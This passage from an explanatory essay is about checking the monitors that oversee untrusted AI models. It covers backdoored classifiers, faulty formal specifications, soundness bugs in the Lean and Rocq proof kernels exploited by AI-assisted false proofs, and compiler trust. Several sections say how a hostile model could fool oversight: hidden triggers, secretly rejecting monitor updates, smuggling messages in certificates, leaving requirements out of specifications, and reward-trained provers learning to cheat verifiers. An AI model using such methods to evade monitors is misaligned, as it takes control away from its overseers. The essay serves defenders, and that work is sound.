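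*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) produces what it calls certificates for language models with up to about 3 billion parameters. Each certificate records how closely a reconstruction of each part of the model matches the original on a chosen set of prompts, and anyone can repeat the measurements. In the experiments, the reconstruction copied the original weights, so it would also copy any backdoor. Andric says the certificates are evidence only about the tested prompts. The certificates also include digital fingerprints of the files, which can help confirm that the network being installed is the one somebody tested.

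### What developers can still do

The most dependable remedy is to discard the network and train another with trusted code and data. Many classifiers are small enough to make this practical. The developers should generate the random numbers themselves, because the 2022 theorem shows how an attacker could exploit them. If they have to use an outside service, cryptographic methods can prove that it ran the agreed training correctly. But producing those proofs takes considerably more work than the training itself, and they still need random numbers that the service didn't choose.

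Trusted data is harder to get. If the untrusted model labelled the examples, a monitor trained on them will learn its bad labels even when the training code is clean. People can recheck a sample, but by the 3/n rule, even if they found no errors in 3,000 random labels, a set of a million could still contain almost 1,000 bad ones. In Kaneko's experiments, 1,000 triggers were enough for the models to follow the simple rule with 68% to 83% accuracy, although the triggers made up a much larger share of the training data than 1,000 in a million.

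Developers usually can't retrain the language model behind a prompted monitor, but they can read the prompt and run it on an older model that they have more reason to trust. If the monitor runs on the untrusted model itself, developers have no more reason to trust its verdicts than that model's other unsupported claims.

Held-out tests, which use examples the network's author never saw, are still worth running because they catch a network that performs poorly. But like other random tests, they are very unlikely to find a backdoor.

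The code around the network is ordinary, so developers can hold it to the same kind of safety policy as any other monitor. They can also prove that this code raises an alarm whenever the network's score passes the threshold or fails to arrive.

The same code can restrict the network's input. Suppose it reduces each record to 20 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent opened a protected file or contacted an outside address. There are only about a million possible inputs, as in the flow example with five places, so developers can run the network on all of them, save the answers in a table, and install the table instead of the network. Some answers may be wrong, but people can look up any of them, and simple programs can search the table for combinations that should always raise an alarm.

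Twenty facts aren't enough to determine whether a message was misleading, so a monitor that checks for this has to read the text, which could contain a trigger. If developers can't retrain such a monitor, they can still use it alongside a trusted monitor, as long as it can only add alarms and can't cancel any.

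## Who checks the specification?

Unlike a monitor for misleading messages, the flow monitor has a precise specification, so developers can require a proof that the code meets it. But if the specification is wrong, checking the code against it won't reveal the mistake.

Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, proposes that a program should check a formal proof and a person should check the statement it proves. For example, few people could audit the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem line by line, but the theorem's statement is short. To rely on a formal proof of it, a person only has to confirm that the formal statement has the same meaning as the theorem. Miranda warns that this still isn't trivial, and that a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof. The second warning seems right for monitors, because developers who have a proof will probably stop looking for faults.

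### Four kinds of faulty specification

Each specification in this table allows a useless or harmful monitor. The specification about the wrong object is for a different monitor, which should raise an alarm when an agent sends more data than allowed.

| Fault | Specification | What satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous | If the record has a path from P to N and no flow into N, answer "alarm" | Any program |
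| Too weak | If the answer is "alarm", the record has a path from P to N | A monitor that never raises an alarm |
| About the wrong object | If limit − sent is below zero, answer "alarm" (both are natural numbers) | A monitor that ignores how much the agent sent |
| Silent about side effects | Answer "alarm" if and only if the record has a path from P to N | A monitor that answers correctly and sends the record to a stranger |

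A vacuous specification has a condition that nothing can meet. No record fits the condition in the table, because every path to N ends with a flow into N. Such contradictions are harder to spot in longer statements. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes one from CombiBench, a collection of combinatorics problems for the proof assistant Lean. The problem assumed that a sequence had no period shorter than N, but its definition of "period" made it trivial to prove that a shorter one existed. Anything can be derived from contradictory assumptions, so a prover could reach the required conclusion without doing the intended work.

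A specification is too weak if it leaves out part of what its author wanted. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a plotting library that cut off parts of some graphs. The repaired code had to find the smallest rectangle around a set of points. The specification requires the rectangle to contain every point and each side to touch at least one. Without the second requirement, a program could satisfy the specification by returning an enormous rectangle every time.

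The data-limit specification fails because of how Lean subtracts natural numbers, which can't be negative. If the limit is 100 megabytes and the agent sends 130, the difference should be −30, but Lean gives 0. Since 0 isn't below zero, the specification never requires an alarm. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found several published problems whose meaning had silently changed in this way.

Side effects are easy to leave out because many specifications only relate a program's inputs to its outputs. When Ma and colleagues extended their method to 266 larger programming tasks, 22 failed because such a specification could not express the required change. Most of those changes only renamed or moved code, but some altered side effects.

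### A backdoor that the theorem permits

Philipp found two of these faults in a specification for a program that checks LRAT proofs, the format for showing that no setting of the switches opens a route. AI agents had written the checker and proved it correct. For a formula F and a proof w, the theorem was:

the checker accepts w for F ⟹ F has no solution

The theorem guarantees soundness, the property that matters most, but soundness restricts only which proofs the checker accepts. A checker that rejects valid proofs whenever it meets a hidden trigger still satisfies the theorem. So does one that copies its input to an extra output. Philipp didn't build either backdoor, because the wording of the theorem is enough to show that it allows both. The Isabelle specification was only 26 lines long, so its length can't explain why it fails to rule them out.

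Secret rejection can waste time. If developers install only the monitor updates that the checker approves, the checker's author could also use secret rejection to block the one update that would catch the author's own model. Apart from the benchmarks, only 14 worked examples specified which proofs the checker had to accept.

A completeness theorem closes this gap:

w is a valid proof for F ⟹ the checker accepts w for F

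A checker with a trigger for rejecting valid proofs can't satisfy it. But the checker that copies its input satisfies both theorems, because they cover only the verdict. To rule out the copying, developers need a statement about everything an outsider can observe. For example, it could require that whenever two inputs get the same verdict, everything else an outsider can observe is also the same. This requirement is a hyperproperty, because it compares two runs of the program. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) includes hyperproperties among the things a safety specification can express. Somebody still has to list what an outsider can observe, and could forget running time. In practice, a sandbox that allows only one output is usually simpler.

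Certificates can leak information as well. If 20 places in the flow record have no flows, the closed set that certifies "no alarm" can include or omit each of them, so a hostile monitor can hide a 20-bit message in a valid certificate. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) suggests requiring a proof that the solution is unique as well as correct. The model can then only supply the solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit. In the flow example, developers could require the smallest closed set, which contains exactly the places that data from P can reach.

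### What the log leaves out

Even a faultless specification of the flow monitor concerns the record, while developers care about what really happened. Let R be the set of recorded flows and T the set of flows that took place. A correctness proof gives developers the first of these statements, but they want the second:

R contains a path from P to N ⟹ the answer is "alarm"

T contains a path from P to N ⟹ the answer is "alarm"

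The second follows from the first if T ⊆ R, meaning the record includes every real flow. Suppose an agent copies data from B to C through the clipboard, which the system doesn't log. The data can now travel along P → A → B → C → N, but the record still contains only the original four flows. The monitor outputs "no alarm", the set {P, A, B} is a valid certificate, and any proof about the monitor's code remains valid. The same thing would happen if the logging software dropped a flow.

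Developers can try to make T ⊆ R true by forcing all transfers through one gateway that logs them. The gateway is ordinary software, so they can test or prove that it logs everything that passes through it. They can also assume that every route they can't log was used. If they add the arrows B → C and C → B to every record, the monitor can't miss a leak through the clipboard, but it will also raise an alarm on the original record, even if nobody used the clipboard. Neither method covers a route that nobody thought of.

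### How often are formal statements wrong?

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on five collections of Lean problems that researchers use to test AI provers. Across 13 versions of these collections, with about 10,000 problems in total, the checks raised 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases the checks proved that something was wrong, for example by finding a counterexample to the supposed theorem. Half of the proven faults came from one collection's axioms, which a prover could cite without proving anything.

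These numbers aren't error rates, because the versions overlap and many of the warnings are harmless. They also exclude most errors of meaning, which automatic checks can't detect. But they are evidence that faulty statements survive in collections that many researchers use. Some faults make a problem impossible. The researchers corrected 20 unprovable statements that two AI provers had failed on every time, and one prover then solved three of them and the other solved two. Other faults make a problem too easy. The formal version of a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős was weaker than he had intended, and nobody noticed until an AI system called Aristotle found a trivial proof.

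Specifications for real software seem harder to get right. Ma and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 write specifications for 500 tasks from open-source projects, using three verification systems. On average, only 56% of the specifications passed an audit. A specification could fail in several ways at once:

| Fault | Share of specifications |
|---|---|
| Leaves out part of what the task requires | 42.5% |
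| Rejects correct behaviour | 13.1% |
| Accepts a buggy program | 3.9% |
| Excludes inputs that the program must handle | 3.1% |
| Assumes something false about existing code | 1.9% |

The model usually described functions correctly but covered too few of them. The auditors were also language models and decided by majority vote, so the percentages are estimates. Newer models may do better.

When the researchers supplied a correct specification, the share of tasks that Claude solved rose from 85.0% to 95.1%. When Claude had to write its own, it solved about as many as it did with no specification. Even on tasks it solved, 51% of its own specifications failed the audit, compared with 92% on tasks it didn't solve. Passing tests is therefore weak evidence that a program's specification is right.

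Nothing suggests that Claude's omissions were deliberate. But a hostile model could omit exactly the requirement it would later violate, and this would be hard to distinguish from an honest mistake, because omissions are the most common kind. That is a strong reason not to let an untrusted model make the final decision on the specification of its own monitor.

Relying on tests instead would be worse, though. In the same study, auditors found that nearly a third of the patches that passed every hidden test behaved differently from the known correct patch on some inputs.

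### Testing the specification itself

Some faults show up as inconsistencies between descriptions of the same program. Clover, a system for generating verified code, checks whether the code, its plain-language description and its formal annotations are consistent. Philipp explains that this is necessary because the program verifier Dafny will accept code that meets weakened annotations. Suppose the description of the flow monitor is "raise an alarm if data from P can reach N", but the annotation requires only that the answer be "alarm" or "no alarm". Developers could give another model only the annotation and ask for the simplest program that meets it. If the result is a program that always answers "no alarm", the annotation is too weak. An untrusted model that writes all three texts can make them consistent, so developers should write the plain-language description themselves.

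Developers can also use mutation testing, which means damaging the code on purpose and checking whether the proof still succeeds. A tool makes one small change, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to", and runs the verifier again. If the damaged program still passes, the specification may not cover that part of its behaviour. Philipp tried 492 such changes, and verification rejected 396. Of the 96 that passed, 32 only made a program reject more, which a soundness theorem allows. Another 19 were in example functions that either had no requirement on the result or had one that the altered function still met. Many of the others were harmless.

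Mutation testing suits a weaker verifier because nobody has to understand the proof. But Philipp's tool altered or deleted operations and never added an extra output, so it couldn't have exposed the leak. Developers can partly make up for this by adding their own bad programs. Ma and colleagues, for example, accepted a specification into their benchmark only if the original buggy code failed it. For a monitor, developers should at least confirm that a program that never raises an alarm fails verification.

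Independent reviewers can look for subtler faults. One specification in Philipp's project, which described how a verifier translates programs into logic, went through six independent reviews and failed four. The project's validation program had reported full success every time. The reviewers backed their objections with counterexamples, which other people can check without trusting whoever found them and then keep as permanent tests. A review that finds nothing is much weaker evidence, particularly since most of the reviewers in this project were copies of one model.

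Language models can flag possible errors for people to check. In the Lean audit, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the known errors in a set of 92 problems, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. That many false warnings would be intolerable in everyday programming, but they are more acceptable for a monitor's specification, which may be a page long and which developers need to read carefully anyway.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having AI systems find cases in which two candidate specifications differ. This could help people who can't read formal logic choose between them. If two specifications for the flow monitor differ over the order of events, a model could show the developers a record that only one of them would flag and ask whether they want an alarm.

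### Can people specify the harms that matter?

How far this approach can go is disputed. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want people to stay in charge of specifications, with AI helping to find omissions, while machines write the code and the proofs. They argue mainly that even a superintelligent AI can't prove a false theorem, and that cheap, simple hardware can check its proofs. They imagine DNA synthesis machines that won't run, and drones that won't fly, without a proof of safety. They consider this the only path to guaranteed control of AI systems more capable than people.

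Dalrymple and colleagues propose a design with three parts. A world model describes how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification. They rank specifications from level 0, which means having no specification, to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every situation. Hand-written rules for limited properties are at level 3.

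They acknowledge that whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world, and that people disagree about borderline cases. Developers could specify something easier to measure that normally correlates with harm, but the correlation may break down once a capable system optimises for the measure. Miranda is more optimistic and sees no reason in principle why even love couldn't be formalised.

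Andrew Dickson, one of the critics Ammann answers, argues that a proof can only cover a simplified and uncertain model of the world. Engineers formally verified the onboard software of the lander that carried the Perseverance rover to Mars, but had no proof that it would land safely. Hatfield-Dodds, in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time studying the threats directly. He thinks a proof that a DNA sequence is safe for humans would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

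One reply is that a guarantee can allow for errors in the model. Suppose the world model has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, and a plan provably stays safe in the model for n steps. Dalrymple and colleagues show that it then stays safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − 0.001)^n

If each step has a 0.1% chance of error, the guarantee is about 99% for a 10-step plan but only 37% for a 1,000-step plan. Critics point out that somebody has to justify the 0.1% figure.

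Ammann also argues that a model can be reliable without being precise. It might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, or treat every unlogged route as open, as in the clipboard example. For viruses, she argues that it is enough to check whether any of the virus's proteins could get it into a human cell, and to reject the virus if one might. This is her answer to Dickson's claim that predicting whether a virus is dangerous would require simulating a whole human body. This check would also rule out some useful gene therapies, and Ammann concedes that her wider plan for protection against dangerous viruses is too hard for current technology.

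Ammann's answer reduces the problem by replacing "harmless" with a much more precise specification, "can't enter a human cell", but a virus that destroyed crops would satisfy it. This kind of caution works for uncertainties that somebody has identified, and the critics mostly worry about the ones nobody has. A commenter on Ammann's post asks how anyone could construct such a cautious model of human psychology, given that her proposal is meant for AI systems able to exploit it. Her design avoids some of this risk by containing the AI and releasing only verified solutions, but that limits it to tasks whose solutions people can specify.

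Ammann proposes a further safeguard, a monitor that watches for differences between the world model and reality and switches to a safer backup system. A guarantee that depends on a model gives developers good reason to keep checking the model, although another comment on the post, which calls the monitor an excellent idea, says it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. But the monitor needs its own specification, and it can detect only differences that its sensors record.

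### Proving the ordinary software around an AI

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Ammann doesn't promise complete safety, and she considers the approach unpromising for chatbots because language is too open-ended. She recommends it for areas scientists understand well, such as managing electrical grids. Dickson's criticism applies more to Tegmark and Omohundro's stronger claims than to hers.

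Both sides also see value in proving ordinary software correct. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that it is quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, yet people keep finding serious flaws in basic login software. Ammann thinks verified software could end the contest between attackers who find bugs and defenders who fix them. The seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, already has a full formal proof, though producing it took enormous effort.

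Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but he denies that it can replace other work on AI safety. He expects machine learning to keep outperforming explicitly written programs at many tasks, so the risks of machine learning systems will remain. He also does not think developers can avoid the problem by building only tools, because somebody can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action to take next and carrying out the answer.

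The narrower aim is still very useful to somebody who has to check a monitor, because the monitor's code, the gateway that logs transfers and the login system that protects them are all ordinary software. But a proof about ordinary software can be valid and still leave a system insecure. According to Tegmark and Omohundro, the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was "00000000" for 15 years. A proof that the missiles would launch only after somebody entered the correct code could have been valid throughout.

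## What must be trusted underneath the proof?

Suppose the specification captures exactly what the developers want, and the untrusted model supplies a formal proof that its monitor meets the specification. The proof may be thousands of lines long, so nobody reads it. The developers believe it because a proof assistant accepted it, but a proof assistant is a large program that can have faults.

### How a kernel confines trust

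In the 1970s, Robin Milner and his colleagues in Edinburgh built a proof assistant called LCF, in which only a small part of the program, the kernel, could create a theorem. Paulson's *50 years of proof assistants* explains that theorems have their own data type, and that the programming language allows only the kernel's inference rules to produce values of that type. Users can add search programs as complicated as they like, and Paulson (2017) notes in *Computational Logic* that this code does not compromise correctness.

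A toy kernel for the flow example would need only two rules. One turns a recorded arrow from x to y into the theorem "data can get from x to y". The other combines a theorem about x and y with one about y and z into a theorem about x and z. An untrusted model could write the program that calls these rules. The program might be slow or stop too early, but on the original record it could never produce the theorem "data can get from P to N", because no sequence of calls derives it.

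The proof assistants Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) use a variation on this design. Their search programs write out the whole proof as data, and the kernel then checks it. This lets someone else write a second kernel and check the same data.

The Rocq forum thread *How can Coq accept an unsound proof if the kernel is correct?* describes a limit to this protection. The kernel's guarantee holds despite any bug in the search programs that doesn't corrupt memory, but Rocq users can corrupt its memory, and then the kernel guarantees nothing. A kernel therefore protects well against a faulty search program, but less well against a hostile one running in the same process.

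### Why one fault is enough

A fault that lets a kernel accept a contradiction can make it accept any statement, whereas most software faults affect only the inputs that reach them. Suppose the kernel has accepted both a statement A and its negation, and let Q be "this monitor never misses an alarm". Since A is true, "A or Q" is true, and since A is also false, Q must be true. This argument doesn't depend on how the monitor behaves, so it also works for a broken one. Proof assistants use the name False for a contradiction, so people who attack kernels look for a proof of False.

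Honest users can work for years without meeting such a fault, because triggering it usually takes a strange definition that nobody would write for any other purpose. An author who wants to prove something untrue has to look for such a fault, because a sound checking system would reject the proof. The author doesn't need to be plotting anything, since, as Philipp points out, an agent rewarded for passing a verifier has every reason to find its bugs.

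### The kernel faults of 2026

Lean's soundness record used to be very good. According to *Lean4Lean* (2024), nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version, during its release history, while Rocq's developers had to keep a list of critical bugs. But few users were trying to break either kernel.

In March 2026, Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for proofs of False. It found seven in Rocq, none in Lean's official kernel, and two in nanoda, an independent Lean kernel written in Rust by Chris Bailey. But in July, Patrick Hulin found a fault in Lean's official kernel with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* reasonably played down the fault, because exploiting it required hostile code in the same process as the kernel, and such code already had more direct ways to cheat.

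Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Lean's kernel and nanoda both accepted Kumar's proof. Paulson's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) explains that the proof exploited a bug, and adds that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

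Lean's creator explained the failure in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). Lean users can define a data type in terms of itself, such as a tree whose branches form a list of trees. For nested definitions like this, the kernel generates a helper type, and it dropped arguments that the definition never used before checking them. An invalid expression in one of those arguments could lead to a proof of False. Nanoda did check these arguments, but it had an unrelated fault in how it checked expressions that extract one field from a structure. The proof put an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted in an argument that the official kernel didn't check.

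Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short proof of False on July 28. De Moura's team pushed a repair within an hour, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* announced a corrected release dated the same day. Nanoda's fault had been public for longer and was repaired a week before the report about Lean, so nanoda accepted the false proof only in an outdated version. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda.

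The security advisory *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) concluded that rechecking with an independent kernel had not been sufficient, and warned that anyone using Lean proofs to certify security products would have to check them again. De Moura concluded that independent checking still works, because the forgery needed two distinct bugs. The second kernel did make the attack harder, but an attacker who can search one kernel for faults can also search another. Brossard quotes de Moura himself as commenting, "This is going to keep happening."

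It did keep happening. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* lists twelve changes to the kernel and related checks, of which five repaired soundness faults, including the two from July. In September, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* described three more routes to a proof of False, all of which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported using the company's internal models. A second kernel would have helped with some of these faults more than others:

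| Fault in official Lean | Would nanoda have caught a false proof? |
|---|---|
| Unchecked argument in a nested definition (July) | Yes, if it was up to date |
| Equality test whose answers depended on earlier questions (September) | Yes |
| Missing check on whether an expression is a proposition (September) | No, it accepted the false proof too |
| Counter overflow in the runtime, the support code under every Lean program (September) | Yes, because it doesn't use Lean's runtime |

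The fault in the equality test also shows that an unsuccessful search is weak evidence that a kernel has no faults. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* lists version 4.28.0 among the affected kernels, so the fault was probably already there in March, when Opus 4.6 searched the official kernel and found nothing.

### Comparator and the kernel arena

A Lean file is itself a program. Building it runs the author's code, which can change how Lean reads the rest of the file, including what a line that looks like a theorem means. In a 2025 discussion of checking AI-generated proofs, Rute (2025) argued that a mismatch between the theorem people see and the one Lean checks should count as seriously as a kernel bug. Lean's *Comparator*, which its developers first built for a series of AI mathematics competitions, addresses this danger. The receiver writes a challenge file containing the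 statement without a proof, and the author returns a solution file containing the same statement with one. Comparator then works as follows:

1. It builds each file in a sandbox and exports the result as plain data.
2. It checks that the statement and every definition used in it are the same in both exports.
3. It checks that the proof relies only on axioms that the receiver has permitted.
4. It replays the solution in Lean's kernel and, if the receiver wishes, in nanoda.

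The receiver has to control everything the challenge file imports, and must not have compiled the solution beforehand, because compiling it could have altered the challenge file. The sandbox has to be secure, and at least one of the kernels used has to be correct. Kumar's proof could get past Comparator because this last assumption failed.

Comparator also lets the challenge leave a definition blank, which developers would need if they wanted the model to supply both a monitor and a proof. They might require the monitor to answer "alarm" exactly when the record contains a path from P to N. Lean's documentation warns that authors can game such blanks. Here the model could define the monitor as "alarm if a path exists, otherwise no alarm", using a standard axiom that lets mathematicians define something by cases without a method for telling which case holds. The theorem would be true, but the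 definition would contain no program to run. Developers therefore have to confirm that the monitor compiles, and then that the compiled code does what the definition requires.

The Lean Kernel Arena tests kernels by running each one on a collection of valid proofs and on 97 invalid ones, many of which come from past faults. One invalid proof, *Test "nat-rec-rules"*, targets a mistake that nanoda once made. A kernel must work out the computation rules for a new data type itself and compare them with the rules in the file. If it accidentally compares the file's rules with themselves, it accepts any rules.

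In February the arena had five checkers (Breitner, 2026). By late November it had 36 entries, in languages including COBOL and TeX. The official kernel rejected all 97 invalid proofs, while nine entries accepted at least one. A perfect score is reassuring about known kinds of fault, but an adversary will try to find a new one. The 36 entries are also not all independent. For example, lean4lean, a kernel written in Lean, shared the Collatz fault with the official kernel. According to the arena's page on lean4lean, its author derived it from the official kernel, and it probably shares some of the same bugs.

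### A bet on the next false proof

In September two formal-methods specialists bet $256 on whether a false proof will survive expert scrutiny. The specialist who bet yes wins if, within a year, someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers discuss it, and nobody discovers that it is flawed for at least 48 hours. The flaw may be a subtly wrong statement or an exploited bug.

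He argues that companies have a strong incentive to train AI models by rewarding them for proofs that Lean accepts, because a computer can mark the proofs. Models trained with rewards tend to learn to cheat, and he sees no reason why training on Lean proofs should be an exception. It could then produce models that are practised at getting invalid proofs past both the kernel and the people or programs watching it.

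His opponent, who writes and reviews Lean extensions, also expects models to cheat, but would be surprised if the cheating went unnoticed for long. Comparator reduces the author's work to a file of inert data, which experts can load into a fresh copy of Lean and examine in many ways. For example, if somebody writes out the malformed definition in the Collatz proof as ordinary source code, Lean rejects it before it reaches the kernel. Code that tampers with Lean's internals also has to call distinctive functions, which reviewers can search for. The opponent is less confident about catching wrong statements or a small exploit buried in millions of lines of generated proof.

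The optimistic side of the bet seems stronger for famous conjectures than for monitors. A disproof of the Collatz conjecture attracts suspicion because it would be astonishing if true, whereas developers expect proofs that monitors meet their specifications and may have hundreds of them. Nobody will spend 48 hours looking for the trick in one unless a rule requires it, so a false proof about a monitor could go undetected for much longer than the bet allows.

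### Correct code on faulty foundations

Even a correct kernel checks only what developers ask it to check. Ten AI agents had built and verified lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib. One of the main theorems they proved is that, for any data under a gigabyte, decompressing the compressed version returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (Gopinathan, 2026) describes a test of this code. Gopinathan, who later analysed the Collatz proof, removed the theorems and documentation to hide that the code had been verified, then had a Claude agent attack it. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, along with several memory-checking tools.

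In 105,823,818 runs, it found no memory fault in the library's own code, but it found two faults elsewhere. The archive reader, which nobody had verified, accepted without checking whatever size a file declared for its contents, and could run out of memory. The other fault was in Lean's runtime. When a program requested an extremely large array, the computed size wrapped around to a small number, so the program could write past the end of the memory it received. Every proof about a compiled Lean program assumes that the runtime works. Lean's own kernel also runs on it, and September's counter overflow showed that a runtime fault can lead to a proof of False.

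Compiled code can also behave differently from the logical definition that people reason about. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* exploited a function that extracts part of a text. For one extremely distant position, the logical definition returned an empty text and the compiled version returned the whole text. A Lean command that settles a claim by running compiled code could "prove" that the empty text and the whole text were equal, and from that contradiction prove anything else. This was not a kernel bug, because the command adds an axiom stating that the compiled result is right. Comparator would reject this proof unless the receiver had permitted that axiom. Developers should refuse the axiom for a monitor, even though some legitimate proofs will then take longer to check.

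Many verification tools turn the question into a formula and accept a solver's report of "no solution", without producing a complete proof for a kernel to check. Philipp found soundness faults in five solvers, including clasp and z3, which many program verifiers depend on. Some of the faults appeared only with unusual settings, but z3 and clasp both gave wrong "no solution" answers in their default configurations.

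Certificates are supposed to catch such answers, but he also found faults in three proof checkers. One accepted a refutation whose final step had no support. Another, drat-trim, read numbers with a leading zero in base eight, so 010 meant 8. In the flow example with 100 switches, if one condition required switch 8 to be on and another required switch 010 to be off, drat-trim would find a contradiction and confirm that no setting lets data out. Philipp's formally verified checkers rejected all of these bad proofs.

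A new solver called Sundance had a fault that no checker of this kind can catch. Solver files can make a temporary assumption and later withdraw it. A file might assume that x is 1, withdraw that, and then assume that x is 2, which is consistent. Sundance ignored the withdrawal, reported a contradiction, and supplied a valid proof that x can't be both 1 and 2. Philipp's verified checker correctly accepted the proof, but the proof was about a different problem. As with the flow record, the remedy is for the checker to read the original file itself and compare the proof with that.

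Two trusted programs can read the same file differently. In an early version of Philipp's system, one program confirmed that a formula expressed the right question and another checked its refutation. A specially written name made them split the text differently, so the system certified a false claim. The fourth of the project's independent reviews found the flaw. Philipp then made both programs split text by the same rules, compared them on two million random or altered inputs, and found no further disagreement.

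A verified checker can also go wrong when it reports its verdict. To test this, Philipp's agents swapped the commands for reporting acceptance and rejection in one such checker. The altered program printed "verified" for every proof it rejected, yet it still passed verification because the checker's own proof stopped just before the output. The agents then extended that proof to cover the choice of verdict, and verification caught all 23 deliberate errors of this sort. The few lines that print the verdict must still be trusted.

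### Thompson's compiler

Even a thorough check of a kernel's source code doesn't establish what the machine runs. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, made this argument in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* by describing a compiler with two hidden rules. When it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password. When it compiles a clean copy of its own source code, it adds both rules to the new compiler. The attacker can then delete every trace of the rules from the source code, so that people who read it find nothing wrong but still get the backdoor when they rebuild the compiler with the existing one.

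A compiler like this could just as easily recognise a proof kernel and make it accept one particular false proof. Building from reviewed source would have defeated part of the xz attack, but building a monitor that way gives no protection if the untrusted model has had a chance to alter the compiler.

David A. Wheeler developed a countermeasure called diverse double-compiling. Suppose developers have a compiler's source code, S, and a working compiler, A, supposedly built by compiling S with A itself. They also need a second compiler, T, from a different origin.

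1. They compile S with T, which gives a new compiler B.
2. They compile S with B, which gives another compiler C.
3. They compare C with A, byte by byte.

B and A contain different machine code because different compilers produced them. But if both are faithful translations of S, they behave identically, so both compile S to the same bytes, and C equals A. If A contains a hidden rule that copies itself into new compilers, the rule's code is in A but not in C, and the comparison fails. In his 2009 dissertation, Wheeler proved that the method works under stated assumptions, applied it to the GCC compiler, and used it to expose a Lisp compiler with a deliberate backdoor.

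T can be slow and have bugs, as long as it compiles S correctly and doesn't add the same hidden rule. The compilers also have to be deterministic, because a time stamp in the output would make the files differ. The developers have to trust the programs that run the steps and compare the files. A compiler archived before the untrusted model existed would be a good choice for T. A match shows only that A corresponds to S, so somebody still has to check S for a backdoor.

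### Verified compilers and kernels

A verified compiler also prevents accidental mistakes in translation. Xavier Leroy's CompCert, a C compiler, comes with a Rocq proof that the machine-level program behaves as the source program allows. Gopinathan recalls a 2011 study in which random testing found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimisations but found some in its unverified front end, the same pattern as in lean-zip.

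CompCert must be compiled with an ordinary compiler before it can run, so Thompson's argument applies to it. The developers of CakeML, a verified compiler for a language in the ML family, closed this gap by running the compiler on its own source code inside the proof assistant HOL4, so their theorem covers the compiler's machine code. The guarantee for cake_lpr, an LRAT checker built with CakeML, also covers its machine code. Philipp found his own checker about eight times faster, but it relies on the ordinary Rust compiler. For a monitor that developers check once, that speed seems a poor reason to give up the stronger guarantee.

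Candle, which Kumar co-wrote, applies the same technique to a proof assistant. It is a version of HOL Light, whose kernel is only a few hundred lines long. Kumar and coauthors proved in HOL4 that every theorem Candle's machine code produces is true in the standard meaning of its logic. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so their proof assumes a somewhat stronger set theory, which few mathematicians would doubt. The proof also relies on HOL4's kernel, which nobody has verified in this way. But people wrote the proof before models could search for kernel faults, so a fault in HOL4 could only have misled them by accident.

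### What holds up against a stronger adversary?

A small kernel has fewer places for a fault and is easier to read. These advantages matter most when the adversary is no cleverer than the readers. Even short code can be faulty, as LEDA's 26-line matching checker was. A kernel's task may matter more than its length. Several of Lean's 2026 faults involved its rules for defining data types, which are much more complicated than anything in HOL Light.

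Adding independent kernels takes little work and would have stopped most of the false proofs described here. But it is less effective against an adversary than against accidents, even when the kernels share no faults. An adversary chooses the proof, so the chances of each kernel missing an error don't multiply as they do for independent accidents. To fool two kernels, the adversary must find a fault in each, which takes roughly the combined effort of two searches, and then fit both faults into one proof, as the Collatz forgery did.

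A verified kernel is the best of these defences against a stronger author, because even a very capable author can't exploit a fault that doesn't exist. The adversary then has to attack the parser, the hardware or the specification. Lean has no fully verified kernel yet. The lean4lean project is working towards one, but it still has parts to verify, including nested definitions, where the Collatz fault was. Developers who can state their claim in a simpler logic could use Candle now, with an independent checker as a second line of defence.

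Developers who need Lean can restrict what a proof may contain. A proof about paths in a finite record has no obvious need for exotic nested data types, so they could refuse any file that defines one. This would reject some valid proofs, but a capable model can usually find another way to prove a true statement.

Developers should also keep the exported proof for every monitor they install, and check it again whenever someone repairs a kernel. A forged proof then works only until someone finds and fixes the kernel bug it exploits. The fastest kernel in the arena checks Mathlib, Lean's huge library of formal mathematics, in about a minute of processor time, so developers could easily recheck their monitors' proofs every night.

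## What happened when AI agents wrote their own checkers?

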